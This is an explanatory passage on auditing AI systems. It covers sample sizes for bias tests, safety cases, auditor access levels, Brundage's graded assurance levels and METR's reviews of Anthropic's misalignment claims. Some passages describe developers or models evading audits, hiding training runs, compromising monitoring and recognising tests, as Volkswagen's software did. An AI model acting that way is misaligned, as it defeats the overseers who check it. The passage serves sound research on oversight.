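These trials must also be independent and come from real conditions of use. If the company films 300 volunteers and extracts 100 frames of each, it has 30,000 images but only 300 faces. If errors depend mainly on the face, the test provides little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which give an error-rate bound of one in 100. Posed photographs would not show how the system performs in rain or poor light. To support a bound of one in 10,000 for one ethnic group, the company would need to test about 30,000 people from that group.

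Even a successful test cannot determine whether that error rate, about four wrong flags in a crowd of 40,000, is acceptable.

The CV company has a different problem, because the two rates it compares are both fairly high. Suppose its tool shortlists 60 of 200 men (30%) and 48 of 200 women (24%). The impact ratio is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80, exactly the level in the US guideline.

Chance affects both rates. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is

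√(1/48 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) ≈ 0.166.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Converting back from logarithms means dividing and multiplying 0.80 by about 1.38, which gives an interval of 0.58 to 1.11. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that shortlists women at little more than half the rate for men, and with one that slightly favours women.

A rule that passed or failed tools at 0.80 would depend heavily on luck. If the true ratio were exactly 0.80, about half the samples of this size would fall below 0.80. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.75 and 0.85. A large employer may have that many applicants, but a small one could hire for decades without reaching that number.

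Pooling data from several employers would increase the sample size, but it could hide a problem at one of them. An auditor should at least publish the interval with the ratio, so that readers can see that a ratio of 0.80 is less certain when it comes from 400 applicants than from 10,000.

### Has anything changed since the assessment?

The rules on substantial modification require a new assessment after some changes, but the risk from small updates can accumulate. If the CV company updates its model 24 times a year, and each update has a 2% chance of making the rankings noticeably worse for some group, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 38%.

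Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when a key condition is no longer met. They also suggest checking each part of a system about as often as it changes. For the CV tool, an auditor might review the company's management once a year and repeat the bias tests after each new model, and software could compare shortlisting rates daily.

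A certificate with conditions would be more useful than one with only an expiry date. It might read: "Valid for version 4.2, for office jobs in Germany, while fewer than 10% of CVs are in a language other than German." An employer in Austria could see that nobody had tested the tool for its applicants. But buyers would have to read the conditions and keep checking them, and some would look only for the logo.

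### The case for auditing the company

Defenders of process audits can argue that most of these points support their case. If a convincing test needs 30,000 trials and goes out of date within weeks, an assessor cannot establish much by testing a product once. It may be better to check whether the company tests properly, notices faults and corrects them.

Jacobs and colleagues argue for such audits partly because some systems keep learning, and skewed feedback loops can make them more biased over time. Suppose the CV tool ranks applicants with foreign degrees slightly too low. Recruiters interview fewer of them and so hire fewer. When the company retrains the tool on those hiring decisions, it learns to rank such applicants even lower. A test before the first sale would show only a small gap. An auditor who asked how the company chooses its training data could spot the loop before the gap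 grew.

The company can also collect far more evidence than an assessor. If 100 hospitals each take 1,000 chest X-rays a month, the X-ray company could learn from 100,000 images a month, provided the hospitals report what later happened to the patients. An audit of that monitoring could be more useful than another test on 5,000 old images.

This is a good argument for auditing the company as well as the product, but not for auditing the company alone. A firm can follow excellent procedures and still use a bad measure of fairness, and even good monitoring finds a fault only after it has started to affect people. Jacobs and colleagues themselves want both kinds of assessment to be mandatory.

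### How much should an assessor see?

With *black-box access*, an assessor can send inputs to a system and see the outputs, as a customer can. This is enough to measure the difference between the rates at which men and women are shortlisted. It is less useful for finding rare failures or working out their cause.

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue for two further kinds of access. *White-box access* covers the model's parameters and internal calculations, which let an assessor search for failures much more efficiently than by trial and error. *Outside-the-box access* covers information about the system, such as its training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For example, an assessor might see that the CV tool's training data included very few applicants over 60, and so test that group more thoroughly.

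For the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to have access to versions without safeguards, so that they can see what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Auditors should also have incident reports, internal risk assessments and decision logs, and be able to interview staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

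Giving auditors deeper access creates risks. If a model leaked, criminals could use it without safeguards, and a firm that audits two competitors might pass one's secrets to the other. To reduce these risks, auditors can work on the company's premises or in secure computing environments. Such environments can also stop the company from watching the tests and preparing for the next round. But Brundage and colleagues report that one such environment, tried by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, had so far run only small systems that were not in commercial use.

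The AI Act lets notified bodies examine a model's parameters only as a last resort. That limit would be hard to defend for a system whose worst failures were too rare to appear in 30,000 trials.

### A safety case for the X-ray software

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The NHS in England also requires makers of health software to write one.

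The X-ray company might start with this claim: "The software is acceptably safe as an aid to radiologists who read every adult chest X-ray themselves, on scanner models A, B and C." It would then break the claim into smaller ones that a reviewer can check. The table shows four of them:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The software marks at least 90% of tumours | It marked 920 of 1,000 confirmed tumours, in images from five hospitals that supplied no training data | The hospitals may not be typical |
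| It does so on every supported scanner | On scanner C, it marked 182 of 200 | The sample is small, and the true rate could be as low as 86% |
| Radiologists still find tumours that it misses | In a trial, they found as many of these with the software as without it | Radiologists may rely on it more after months of use |
| The company would notice a fall in accuracy | It compares its marks with later diagnoses every month, and a notified body has audited the process | Some hospitals may not send their diagnoses |

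The overall average of 92%, with a 95% interval of about 90% to 94%, supports the 90% claim, but the result for scanner C, on the second line, does not yet support it. Someone who saw only the average would miss this problem. A reviewer could ask for more images or tell the company to remove scanner C from the claim.

The audit of the company supports only the last claim, and a management-system certificate would belong there too.

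Safety cases can also fail badly. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed serious dangers.

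Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the system approved and chooses the evidence, so a reviewer needs time and expertise to look for what is missing. The method also does not define "acceptably safe". The X-ray company chose the 90% figure, and a reviewer or regulator still has to decide whether missing one tumour in ten is good enough.

### Tests of the whole system

The US standards institute NIST offers a model for independent product testing. Developers submit face-recognition algorithms, and NIST runs them on images the developers have never seen. It publishes the results with the developers' names but issues no certificates.

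In 2019, NIST tested almost 200 face recognition algorithms for differences between demographic groups. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others, though the gap varied widely between algorithms. A buyer could use these results to choose a better algorithm, whereas a certificate that every supplier held would not help. But NIST used images such as police and visa photographs, so a stadium operator would still need to know how an algorithm performs with the stadium's own cameras.

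A test that Britain's National Physical Laboratory published in 2023 came closer to real conditions. It covered the live face-recognition system that London's police use. With a watch list of 10,000 people, and at the recommended setting, the system wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting. At lower settings, which flag more people, wrong matches affected Black people disproportionately. A police force could therefore buy a system with good test results and get worse results by lowering the setting.

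Certification schemes could build on such tests. A certification body might test a customer's copy of the software on secret data in realistic conditions, and certify one version with stated settings. Such a certificate would be much better evidence of safety than certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

Such schemes are expensive, because somebody has to collect the data, check that the answers are correct and replace the data if they leak. Companies may also design their products for the test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road and found them higher than in the test. The EU has since added road tests to its approval procedure for cars.

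### Graded audits for frontier AI developers

The CV company might build its tool on a *general-purpose model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of these models have their own duties under the AI Act and can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. A model on its own does not go through conformity assessment, so it gets no notified-body certificate or CE mark.

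Some researchers want outsiders to examine the most capable AI models, or *frontier* models, much more closely. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that one of them, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, had launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that advocates independent audits. The technology site The Decoder put its funding at $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

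In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and his co-authors propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). Auditors would state the level with their conclusions, so that readers knew how far to trust them. All the costs are the researchers' own rough estimates:

| Level | How auditors work | What they could find | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, relying heavily on what the company states | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
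| AAL-2 | Several months, relying mainly on evidence they gather themselves | Careless work and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside their sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with access to all models and relevant staff | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
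| AAL-4 | Continuous work by several teams, with unannounced inspections and checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if enough investment began soon.

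The higher levels would address several failures seen in other industries. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor, as in the Gujarat trial. Unannounced inspections at AAL-4 would make it harder for a company to hide evidence, as PIP did with its gel. Auditors would also examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm there before any customer uses it.

The levels would show buyers how thorough an audit was, which a plain certificate does not. Finding no serious problem in three weeks is much weaker evidence than finding none in three years with access to everything, but a company could get the same logo for either. Buyers would still need to know that AAL-1 is the lowest level and that its auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust.

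Some of the proposal's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain work from it, although they also know better than most what an assessor can miss. If only a few firms could do the audits, each would depend on a few very large clients. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and they propose a body to oversee the auditors. The costs would be small for a leading AI laboratory. But even the cheapest level of audit would cost a CV company with sales of €10 million about 3% of its annual turnover, so a simpler product would need a cheaper audit.

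### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Recent reviews by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, show how an outside body can examine a safety claim. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, which, like a safety case, consists of numbered claims and sub-claims. In one part, Anthropic claimed that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, which roughly means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

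Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that claim for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

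An auditor who certifies a company gives a single answer, so a certificate can't express a judgement like that of the METR reviewers, who could accept a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it may not be low for the next, more capable model. A buyer would have more reason to expect the risk to stay low if it were low because the safeguards worked.

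Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither.

METR (2026) had also found, in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, that the company did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the same subject in the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

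Anthropic has since offered more access. In October, it announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A Ukrainian news report describes the terms (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in certain narrow categories, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

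Giving evaluators more access does not always give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers got a better-informed opinion than in the earlier review but could check less of the reasoning behind it.

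They therefore have to trust METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the job, and quotes its disclosure that some employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, which answers part of the criticism by giving METR the right to publish without a veto. But the criticism about authority still stands, because METR can publish its doubts about a model but cannot stop Anthropic from releasing it. A notified body, by contrast, can keep the face-identification company's software off the market by refusing a certificate.
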